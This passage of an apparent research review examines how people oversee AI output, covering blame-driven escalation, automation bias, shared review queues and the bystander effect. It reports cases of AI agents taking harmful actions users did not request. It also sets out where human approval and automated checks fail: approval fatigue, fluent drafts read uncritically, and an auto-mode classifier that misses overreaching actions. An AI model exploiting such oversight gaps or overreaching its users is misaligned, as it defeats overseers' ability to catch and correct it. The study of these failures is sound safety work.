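Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that explains punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. It assigns responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In the main version of the game, the chance of an unfair split before anyone acted was about 39%, based on what the players went on to do. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it to 100%. On this measure the delegator was about 2% responsible, although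 he received a quarter of the two players' combined punishment. Outsiders may see an escalation similarly. If everyone expects the second reviewer to read the file, sending it to him hardly seems to raise the chance of a faulty ruling, and his approval seems to cause it.

In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, participants read short accounts of legislators delegating decisions to agencies. They placed significantly less blame on legislators who delegated than on those who acted directly, even when the agency could not change the result. Escalating to a second reviewer might therefore shield the first from blame even if the second has no real authority to overturn the draft.

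Colleagues judge escalation more harshly than outsiders do. Blunden (2019) found that people who were handed a decision thought worse of the person who had delegated it than of someone who had only asked for advice, because they saw the delegator as shirking. When the same two people exchange cases every week, this resentment would give each of them a personal reason not to escalate. It would matter less to a reviewer who never meets the person receiving her referrals.

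### Defensive decisions at work

The nearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from surveys. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, call a decision defensive when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another to protect herself. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5, with 80% reporting at least one and 17% reporting at least five.

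A reviewer who thinks she should approve a draft but escalates it to be safe fits this definition. The survey covered many other kinds of decision, though. One manager kept a troublesome senior colleague to avoid a confrontation, and another hired a weaker internal candidate under pressure from above. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the managers' examples, and yielding to superiors for 19%. The survey doesn't show how often anyone passed a decision on to someone else.

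Managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that treated failures as something to learn from instead of looking for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and all the factors the researchers measured explained only about 13% of the variation between managers when combined. Since both answers came from the same questionnaire, managers who dislike their teams may have given more negative answers throughout. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) supports a causal link with an experiment in which 315 managers in a large organisation responded to scenarios. They made more defensive decisions when both psychological safety (confidence that the team won't punish people for admitting mistakes) and an authentic leader were missing, but either one was enough to prevent the increase.

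In *Bureaucratic incapacity in transition democracies*, Hajnal (2005) asked managers in Hungary's central government how often they consulted their supervisor on matters that the law entitled them to settle alone. About 70% of those who answered said usually or always. Hajnal used "consulting" as a polite word for pushing the decision upwards, because nobody would admit to avoiding decisions. Some of these managers may have asked for a view and then decided for themselves, so the true rate of escalation was probably lower.

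He also describes a project director at a Hungarian agency who would not choose even between two minor variants of a small part of a plan. Every such question went to the director general, who rarely had time. The plan should have taken a month but took five, leaving five months to carry it out instead of ten.

Yet Hajnal found no overall link between how often an organisation pushed decisions up and how well it performed. Ministries, which handle unpredictable policy questions, performed worse when they pushed more decisions up, while local offices with routine casework performed better. He had only a handful of ministries to compare, and he measured performance by asking staff about topics like teamwork and job satisfaction. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a high escalation rate is harmful in work as repetitive as checking AI drafts.

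### From unpleasant choices to hidden faults

In most of these experiments, people can see that the choice is unpleasant. A participant booking a two-star hotel, for example, knows the boss will be unhappy. But a referee reading a fluent ruling that omits a letter about unsafe staffing may see nothing to regret and so approve it, however much she fears blame. Fear of blame lowers the level of doubt at which she escalates, but it doesn't make her doubt a draft whose fault she hasn't noticed. If she thinks a draft has a 0.3% chance of being faulty when the real chance is 10%, she will approve it even under the private rule.

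Fear of blame may also lead reviewers to escalate the wrong cases. Suppose the law clearly requires the referee to deny benefits to a claimant with a sick child. The draft denial is probably correct, but she would rather not sign it. The experiments on delegation suggest that she might escalate this case but not the fluent draft with the missing letter. Her colleague would then spend his time on rulings that are painful to issue, many of which need no second opinion.

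Everyone in the Zurich experiment could see the unfair split and who had chosen it, but errors in review often stay hidden because a claimant who loses may never appeal. If only one faulty ruling in ten comes to light, the Nevada reviewer's expected blame for approving a draft falls from 100p to 10p. She would then escalate to the careful colleague only when the chance of error exceeded about 5.9%, a higher threshold than the organisation would like. Fear of blame should therefore cause too many escalations where errors are likely to surface, and perhaps too few where they are not.

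The low escalation rates in the fraud study described earlier can't show whether reviewers escalate to avoid blame, because its analysts were reviewing past transactions and nobody would suffer from a mistake. A proper test would follow the Zurich design, with two groups reviewing the same AI drafts and only one having to answer for errors afterwards. If that group escalated more drafts, fear of blame would be the likely reason.

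A recent experiment does concern people who oversee AI, although they couldn't pass decisions on to anyone else. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, the screen listed six possible actions, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one available, supposedly because the rest were unsafe. The last emergency always ended in a crash, and participants then rated how much they agreed that they had been responsible for it.

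Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt they had done less to cause the crash. There was no significant difference between having two, four and six actions. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, perhaps because this could not save the drone. Restricting the actions improved decisions in the earlier emergencies only when it left a single action, which was also the condition in which participants felt less responsible.

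The study measured what overseers felt about themselves, not how much others would have blamed them. Its bearing on escalation is indirect and could go either way. A reviewer who can in practice only approve the AI's draft may feel so little responsibility that she has no urge to escalate it and little urge to read it. A reviewer with a real choice between approving and rejecting will feel more responsible, which may make her read more carefully but also gives her the motive to delegate that Steffel and her colleagues found.

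### Innocent reasons for a high rate

A reviewer who escalates half her drafts may be avoiding blame or doing what the organisation's rule requires. Escalating half is right if her colleague is careful and half her drafts each have a 4.3% to 57% chance of being faulty. New kinds of case or a change in the AI system can put many drafts into that range at once.

*Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports signs that people delegate both to avoid blame and because they are uncertain. About 800 people could make an investment choice with real money or delegate it to an earlier participant whose results they had seen. A surprisingly large share delegated even trivial choices, which the researchers take as a sign of blame-shifting. More people delegated complex choices, where doubt about one's own judgment is a reasonable motive. The same escalation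 queue could contain some cases that reviewers referred to avoid blame and others that they referred because they were unsure.

Vague rules are another cause. Hajnal explains that where written rules cover most situations clearly, officials answer only for following them, so they can decide a case without worrying about how it turns out. Where the rules are missing or ambiguous, an official who decides alone may have to answer for the result. If the guidance doesn't say whether unsafe staffing is a good reason to quit, a careful referee will send every such case upwards. She may well be avoiding blame, but the guidance is at fault, and clearer wording might remove most of these referrals.

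Some reviewers escalate because they lack the authority to reject. A reviewer who can only approve or escalate has no threshold above which she rejects instead. If the colleague she escalates to errs 10% of the time, she should escalate every draft with more than a 4.3% chance of being faulty, including those she is certain are wrong. Her escalations will then include every draft that a more senior reviewer would have rejected herself. A manager comparing the two would think her more timid, even if they had judged every draft identically.

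Lack of time can produce the same figures. In the German survey, 13% of the examples of defensive decisions involved a shortage of resources, usually staff. One manager said they had too few people to examine the facts thoroughly, so the consequences stayed uncertain and decisions were late or defensive. Similarly, a referee with three minutes per file can't read enough to reduce her doubt. If her colleague is careful, even the organisation's own rule can favour sending the draft on unread.

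## How carefully people check AI output before passing it on

Whether a reviewer follows the organisation's rule or her own, she can escalate only based on the doubts she has, and those depend on how closely she has looked at the output. Experiments on people who supervise machines suggest that many look too briefly to form any doubts.

### How automation bias works

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person doesn't check because the machine raises no warning. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's output even though other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the Nevada draft doesn't mention the letter about unsafe staffing. If the referee never opens the file as a result, she commits an error of omission. If she reads the letter but still signs because the draft states so confidently that the man had no good reason to quit, she commits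 an error of commission. Requiring her to open every file might prevent the first error but not the second.

The standard explanation comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments on automated and decision support systems. Parasuraman and Manzey connected automation bias with complacency, which means monitoring a machine too loosely because it usually works, and argued that attention is central to both. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention between them. If a machine handles one of the tasks and seldom fails, that task is the obvious one to watch less closely, and doing so causes no harm until the machine makes a mistake. In the experiments, complacency appeared when people's manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention.

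On this account, the reviewer isn't lazy, and telling her to be careful will not help much. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

Their review predates language models, whose written drafts differ from the warning lights and recommendations of older systems. A silent alarm gives the operator nothing to read, but a draft ruling includes a summary of the facts and a chain of reasoning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A referee who spends ten minutes on such a draft can feel that she has examined the case when she has examined only the machine's account of it.

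### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The largest test of how people check an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic. Its programming agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check called auto mode would replace most of these prompts by default, and published a study in support of the change.

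A research vendor hired 1,053 people for what the testers thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

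Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom rows matter most for anyone who plans to have people review what an automated check lets through. People caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, well below their 15% rate on the commands it blocked. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. If every command had gone through both, they would have stopped 943 together, compared with 937 for the check alone.

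Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

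Fatigue explains only a small part of the result. If all the testers had done as well as those early in a session, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 870. Most of them were approving commands without much scrutiny before they had time to get tired.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure directly to other reviewers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, had none of their own code at risk, and may have assumed that nothing there could do harm. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic was defending a product decision, and it chose both the commands and the comparison. Finally, a referee who reads one ruling at a time and will sign her name to it has a different job from a programmer who has to dismiss a prompt to continue working.

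Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The automated check also misses dangerous actions. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the study would still have gone through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what its user wanted. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote then that the tool was no replacement for careful human review where the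 stakes are high, and it still advises users to review changes to critical systems themselves. The study, however, compared the tool with the review that people actually gave, which was rarely careful.

### Why users reject plans but not prompts

In the same company's usage data, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans and approve prompts by reflex.

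The rejection rates alone can't establish that. If 3% of commands are bad, a perfect reviewer would reject 3% of them, but so would someone who rejected one in 33 without reading any. The right rejection rate depends on how many items are faulty, and plans probably give users far more to object to. Few people have preferences about a command that lists the files in a folder, but a plan can be safe and competent and still not be what the user had in mind. Rejecting it may just be how they ask for a different one.

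The contrast rules out one explanation, that Claude Code's users will approve whatever it shows them. They are willing to refuse when they care about the question and can answer it. They also see a plan as a whole, whereas prompts interrupt the work dozens or hundreds of times a day and each shows only a fragment of it.

Users' settings are better evidence of inattention than the 3%. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Someone who does this approves commands before they are written, and therefore without reading them.

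People who read a plan carefully may also check the resulting work less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Having checked the plan, users may not look for places where the agent departed from it. A referee might make the same mistake if she approved an outline of a ruling and then signed the full text without checking it against the outline.

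The usual proposal is to ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every step in an agent's longer sequences of actions, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and hard to reverse an action is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all its changes together. Both proposals are consistent with the contrast between plans and prompts, but neither source tests whether people catch more faults this way.

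### Doctors and a failing machine

Anthropic's testers each faced a single bad command. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system that has been working well gradually breaks down.

Researchers asked 48 participants to listen to 40 heartbeat recordings and classify each as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. The paper calls the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. All of them read beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set the recommendations by hand. They made 90% of them correct in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last set, they also paired each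 sound with the picture of a different heartbeat, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last set was wrong, so participants must have overridden the system most of the time. They still did worse than they would have done alone. Half of the participants gave an answer before they saw each recommendation, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not decline significantly across the four sets.

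Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. A person working with the system should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard while the system was working well, scoring 81% when the system scored 90%. They missed the second standard once the system began to fail.

Few of the 48 realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, six (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting, and the number rose to 18 (37.5%) when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

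On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Confidence in their own classifications fell by a similar amount, from 3.39 to 3.04, but sooner. In the group that answered first, confidence in the unaided answers fell even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people who disagreed with the system to question themselves.

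### Whether judging first helps

Giving an answer before seeing the machine's is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think for themselves when they decide. In theory, a recommendation seen first acts as an anchor and pulls the person's own judgment towards it. Schlicker and colleagues expected the technique to help, but it made no detectable difference on average over the whole experiment. In the last set, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first.

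With 24 people in each group and only ten recordings in the set, that last gap could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. All the experiment's results are also limited because the sets always came in the same order, the decline was unusually steep, and participants had no patient to examine. The mismatched pictures in the last set make it hard to tell how much of the final drop the bad recommendations caused.

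Other research gives more support to the idea of an anchor. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Even physicians did this, and they deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

Both findings can be true. Seeing the recommendation first may increase deference, while judging first may still not protect people who can change their answer afterwards. Someone might classify a heartbeat correctly, then switch to a wrong answer after seeing that a supposedly 96% accurate system classified it differently. She has done all the thinking that cognitive forcing requires, but loses the benefit when she changes her answer.

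Mitchell and colleagues also recommend recording one's own view first partly because it leaves a record for later analysis. The heartbeat experiment supports this, since without the unaided answers nobody could have known that the participants' skill had held up while their assisted results got worse. An escalation pipeline could also use the stored first answers to automatically escalate any item where the reviewer's answer conflicts with the AI's, even if the reviewer has since changed her mind.

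### When more checking adds confidence but not accuracy

Some reviewers investigate beyond the draft. This can uncover faults, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that it can also make people surer of a wrong answer. Lijo's model of checking makes investigation look reliably useful because, in it, each extra minute brings some further chance of finding a fault.

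The research was on scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In one of its two studies, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave their own estimate, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

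Participants were on average more confident in the model's answer after the research than before, even on questions the model had got wrong. This also happened in a group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming details of the model's argument made people more confident in its conclusion. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. A referee could likewise become more confident in a draft denial by verifying the dates, the employer's name and the cited statute, all of which are correct, without ever looking for a letter that the draft leaves out.

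Two attempts to help people check had little success. Half of the freelancers received a list of research questions, written by the model, for testing its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. Experts judged that only about 40% of those questions were likely to be useful to a layperson. In the other study, 192 people discussed questions with the older model GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it was associated with better results on the questions where the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a drafting tool that also wrote the best case for the claimant might help a referee more than one that only explained its ruling.

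A separate group of ten people researched the 48 questions without AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. These results are consistent with the AI's answers keeping the best researchers from scoring higher, but ten people are too few to establish that.

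The models in these studies are far weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so reviewers get less practice at finding mistakes and have more reason to expect none.

### Whether reviewing wears down the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time because supervising AI erodes the abilities needed to supervise it. Their position paper builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready she is when it fails. They add that poor review can create a feedback loop, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour output that is easy to approve.

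They answer several objections, including that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that people seldom read explanations closely, and that an explanation can itself be wrong or anchor the reader's judgement.

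The evidence for their argument is uneven. Much of what they cite about lasting harm comes from early studies and self-reports, and they present the feedback loop as a possibility. The experiments above were too short to test it. In the heartbeat study, participants' unaided accuracy held steady over 40 recordings while their assisted accuracy fell, so they still had the skill but didn't rely on it. The argument tends to group this problem with the loss of skill. Remedies that change how reviewers use their own judgment, such as holding them accountable for their accuracy, would be more promising here, while retraining would suit skills that had faded.

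### Which faults reach the second reviewer

A reviewer has no reason to escalate a fault she hasn't noticed, so she may escalate mostly drafts that look odd and approve well-written drafts that have serious faults. This is an inference from the experiments on approval, none of which let people escalate.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. Ten of the 50 look odd, and the first reviewer escalates nine of them. The other 40 read well, and she escalates five, which is close to the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. She also escalates 60 drafts that look odd but have no faults. Her colleague receives all 74 drafts and finds the 14 faulty ones. Nearly one in five escalated drafts was faulty, so both reviewers appear to be doing well. But 36 faulty drafts have gone out, and her colleague could not have caught them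 because he never received them.

Anthropic's automated check works the same way and has the same limit. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage re-examines only those. Anthropic reports that the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the second stage cleared some that the first had rightly flagged, and it could not catch any that the first had missed.

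Some evidence suggests that the inference is too pessimistic. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference. People in the heartbeat experiment lost confidence as the system failed, even though most never noticed the failure. They might have escalated more often if they had been given a button for it. But they would have escalated because they doubted themselves, and a senior doctor who read "not sure about this one" would not have learned that the system had failed.

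A direct test would mix faulty drafts in with real ones. The faults would be equally serious, but only some would make the draft look odd. Reviewers could approve, reject or escalate each draft, and the test would record whether they opened the source documents. If the inference is right, reviewers will escalate fluent drafts with hidden faults hardly more often than fluent drafts with none. If they escalate the faulty ones clearly more often, even when they can't say what is wrong, then vague unease helps catch faults and organisations should make it easy to act on. Placing the faults at random points in a long session would also show what tired reviewers do when they can escalate. Anthropic's testers could only approve or block, so nobody knows how many of the 910 who approved would have passed the command to someone else.

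## Shared queues and the bystander effect

An escalated item may go to a team instead of a named colleague. Suppose Nevada's imaginary referee presses "refer" and the care home worker's appeal appears in an inbox that five senior referees share. Only one of them needs to open it, and each can reasonably expect another to do so. The appeal might then sit unread for days. Or a referee might open it but read it less closely than she would if it were hers alone. Research on bystanders deals mostly with the delay, while experiments on people who monitor machines in pairs deal with the quality of the checking.

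### Hearing a seizure over an intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students at New York University sit alone in a small room and discuss college life over an intercom. Each session had one real student, and every other voice was a recording. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not hear how anyone else was reacting. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes his microphone cut out. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

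| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Reported it before the microphone cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed four others could hear it. Students who hadn't reported it within three minutes never did.

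Darley and Latané suggest that the presence of others spreads both the duty to help and the blame for not helping. When people can't see what the others are doing, each may assume that somebody has already gone for help. A referee looking at a shared inbox is in much the same position, unless the software shows who is working on what.

The students who stayed in their rooms often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, and many had trembling hands. Darley and Latané thought they were still torn over whether to help. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had made no difference to what they did. An organisation is therefore unlikely to learn much by asking its reviewers whether sharing an inbox makes them slower.

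The chance that at least one person helps matters more to the victim than the chance that any particular listener does. If each of n people helps independently with probability P, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With the response rates in the table, that chance is 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. By the time the microphone cut out, the extra listeners had almost exactly made up for each person's greater reluctance, but help came later in larger groups. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had helped, while nobody in the largest groups had. If a queue worked this way, five reviewers would pick up about as many cases as one would, but more slowly.

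### When bystanders do help

Later studies confirmed the effect but found that it varies a great deal. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect. It was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew each other.

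In an earlier experiment by Fischer, summarised by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those with company did. When he was large and brutish, and so more dangerous, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest this is because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. If so, the bystander effect should be strong in AI review, where nothing about a fluent draft looks urgent. The finding about strangers suggests a weaker effect, since the five referees presumably know each other.

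Street-camera footage gives a more encouraging picture of bystanders than laboratory experiments do. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1. On average, 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened, so victims usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing.

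The recordings can't show whether each person would have been more willing to help alone, because the researchers measured only what happened in the scene as a whole. They also counted mild interventions, such as a calming gesture. But the study corrects a common misreading of the bystander effect, that crowds leave victims without help. The effect is a claim only about how likely each individual is to help. Philpot and colleagues cite a reanalysis of older experiments which found that larger groups were more likely to provide help even when the bystanders were separated, as reviewers sharing an inbox often are.

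### Requests that arrive by email

*Electronic Helping Behavior* (Blair, Thompson and Wuensch, 2005) tested the bystander effect by email, which is much closer to an office inbox than a street fight is. In the study, 400 graduate students received a message supposedly from a fellow student who couldn't find the library's website. The message appeared to go to one, two, 15 or 50 people. The reply rate was 36% among students who saw one or two recipients and 14% among those who saw 15 or 50. Replies did not differ significantly between one recipient and two, or between 15 and 50, so responsibility did not simply divide by the number of people.

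If recipients decide independently, the same formula gives the sender a 36% chance of a reply when writing to one person, 59% when writing to two and 90% when writing to 15. The student is far more likely to get a reply by writing to 15 people, even though each of them is much less likely to answer. He would also get about two replies on average from 15 people and seven from 50, so the extra reliability comes from several people doing the same small job. Some of those replies would be polite but unhelpful, and Blair and colleagues counted these as replies too.

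That trade-off is acceptable when the job is to copy a web address, but much less attractive when each reply requires half an hour of reading a case file. Most organisations would also want only one referee per case.

Blair and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that help explain the effect. In one, the apparent number of recipients of a survey request made no difference to how many people responded. A survey needs many answers, so one person's reply doesn't make another's unnecessary. An escalated case is like the library question, because one person can settle it. In the other study, a researcher asked for help in 400 chat rooms. Help took longer to arrive when more people were present, but this link nearly disappeared when the researcher asked someone by name.

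Some evidence comes from medicine, where an unanswered message can harm a patient. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked electronic alerts that told clinicians about abnormal scans. They found that 7.7% of the alerts had no timely follow-up. The odds of this were about twice as high when the alert went to two clinicians, although the plausible range runs from almost no increase to more than three times. The odds were about an eighth as high when the radiologist also spoke to someone. These arrangements were not randomly assigned. Patients whose results go to two clinicians may have more complicated care, and radiologists may phone about the most alarming scans, which would get attention anyway.

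### The volunteer's dilemma

People may leave a job to others even if they feel fully responsible and reason carefully. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which this can happen. Each of N people chooses whether to act, and anyone who acts loses c. If at least one person acts, those who didn't act lose nothing. If nobody acts, everyone loses b, which is larger than c.

Someone who is alone should always act, since c is smaller than b. In a group of identical people who can't coordinate, the symmetric solution is for each to act with some probability. Acting costs c for certain. Waiting costs b, but only if all of the N − 1 others wait too. If each person waits with probability q, the two choices are equally good when c = b × q^(N − 1). Solving for q gives:

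- Chance that a given person waits: (c/b)^(1/(N − 1))
- Chance that nobody acts: (c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

Suppose the burden of reading a referred case is a tenth of what a referee would lose if nobody read it, so c/b is 0.1.

| People sharing the inbox | Chance that each one waits | Chance that nobody takes the case | Average number who take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
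| 5 | 56% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 95% | 9.5% | 2.3 |

As the team grows, the chance that nobody takes a case rises towards 10%. Yet about two people still take each case on average, so the team duplicates work on some cases and neglects others. Software that locks a case once someone opens it would prevent the duplication, but it wouldn't get anyone to open a neglected case.

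Each person's expected loss in this solution is always c, because waiting is no better than acting, so five referees have a combined expected loss of 5c. If they had agreed in advance on one person to take the case, they would have lost only c in total, and someone would certainly have handled the case.

Referees are more likely to neglect long files than short ones. If a case takes four times as long to read but neglecting it does no more harm, c/b rises to 0.4, and the chance that none of the five referees takes it rises from 5.6% to 32%. First reviewers are likely to escalate long and difficult files, so a shared inbox may be least reliable for the cases they most often send to it.

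The original game also assumes that everyone suffers the whole loss when nobody acts. Reviewers may share the blame instead, as in the earlier example of a referee who keeps only a fifth of it. If five referees each bear a fifth of b, the effort of reading equals half of what each stands to lose, and the chance that nobody takes the case becomes 42%. With ten referees who each bear a tenth, the effort equals everything each stands to lose, so none has a selfish reason to start.

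People don't follow these formulas closely. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once in groups of three to about 100. Volunteering didn't fall steadily as groups grew, and a higher cost of volunteering reduced it only in the smallest groups. The percentages above are therefore better as a guide to what could go wrong than as a forecast for a particular team.

Differences between people can also solve the problem. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, shows that if some players dislike unknown odds, larger groups will contain a few who always volunteer, so somebody is certain to act. Many offices have a colleague like this who clears the shared inbox every evening, but the arrangement lasts only while she has the patience and capacity to do the reviews. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility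 Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also argue that differences within a group can overcome the dilemma. If one referee knows the law on unsafe workplaces and could settle the care worker's case in ten minutes, and everyone including her knows this, she is the obvious person to take the case.

### Two people watching the same machine

In the dilemma, a person either acts or does not, but a reviewer can also take a case and do only part of the work. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin studied this by having people monitor an automated system either alone or at the same time as a partner.

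*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes a 2016 experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, worked in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Each person had sole responsibility for two tasks. The third task was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data, which they could see only by clicking on two separate readings. Half believed that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

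Over 144 diagnoses, people working alone made an average of 112 full checks, and those with a partner made 85. Two partners together covered 125 diagnoses, because they both checked 44 of the same ones. A pair therefore did about 50% more checking than one person but covered only 11% more diagnoses, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit from having a partner.

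The gap also widened over the session. People working alone checked slightly more as they got used to the task, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Yet the two groups reported feeling similarly motivated and accountable. Like the students in the seizure experiment, people with a partner seemed unaware that sharing the job had affected how much they checked.

The automation in that study never failed, so the study measured how often participants checked it but not how many failures they missed. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two further experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants who worked with a partner and expected feedback only on the team's performance found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone. Even with both partners' results combined, these teams did no better than one person. But when participants expected feedback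 on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the teams found more failures than individuals did.

Two partners can find more failures together than one person working alone, even if each finds 25% fewer. If one person alone finds 80% of failures and two partners find 60% each, the partners should find 84% together if their misses are independent. The benefit would disappear if people working alone found almost 90% of failures, or if partners tended to miss the same ones. Both are plausible in AI review. For example, two referees who skim the same fluent draft will probably overlook the same missing letter.

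Older research on crews gave similar results. According to Cymek and colleagues, a 2000 study by Skitka and others found that two people monitoring a system made as many errors of omission and commission as one person did. A 2001 study of aircrews, which Skitka co-wrote, found no obvious benefit from teamwork either. The 2000 study didn't record how much each person had checked, so it can't show whether they were loafing or making the same mistakes. The Berlin experiments are more useful for anyone designing a review process because they show that at least part of the problem is effort, which responds to feedback.

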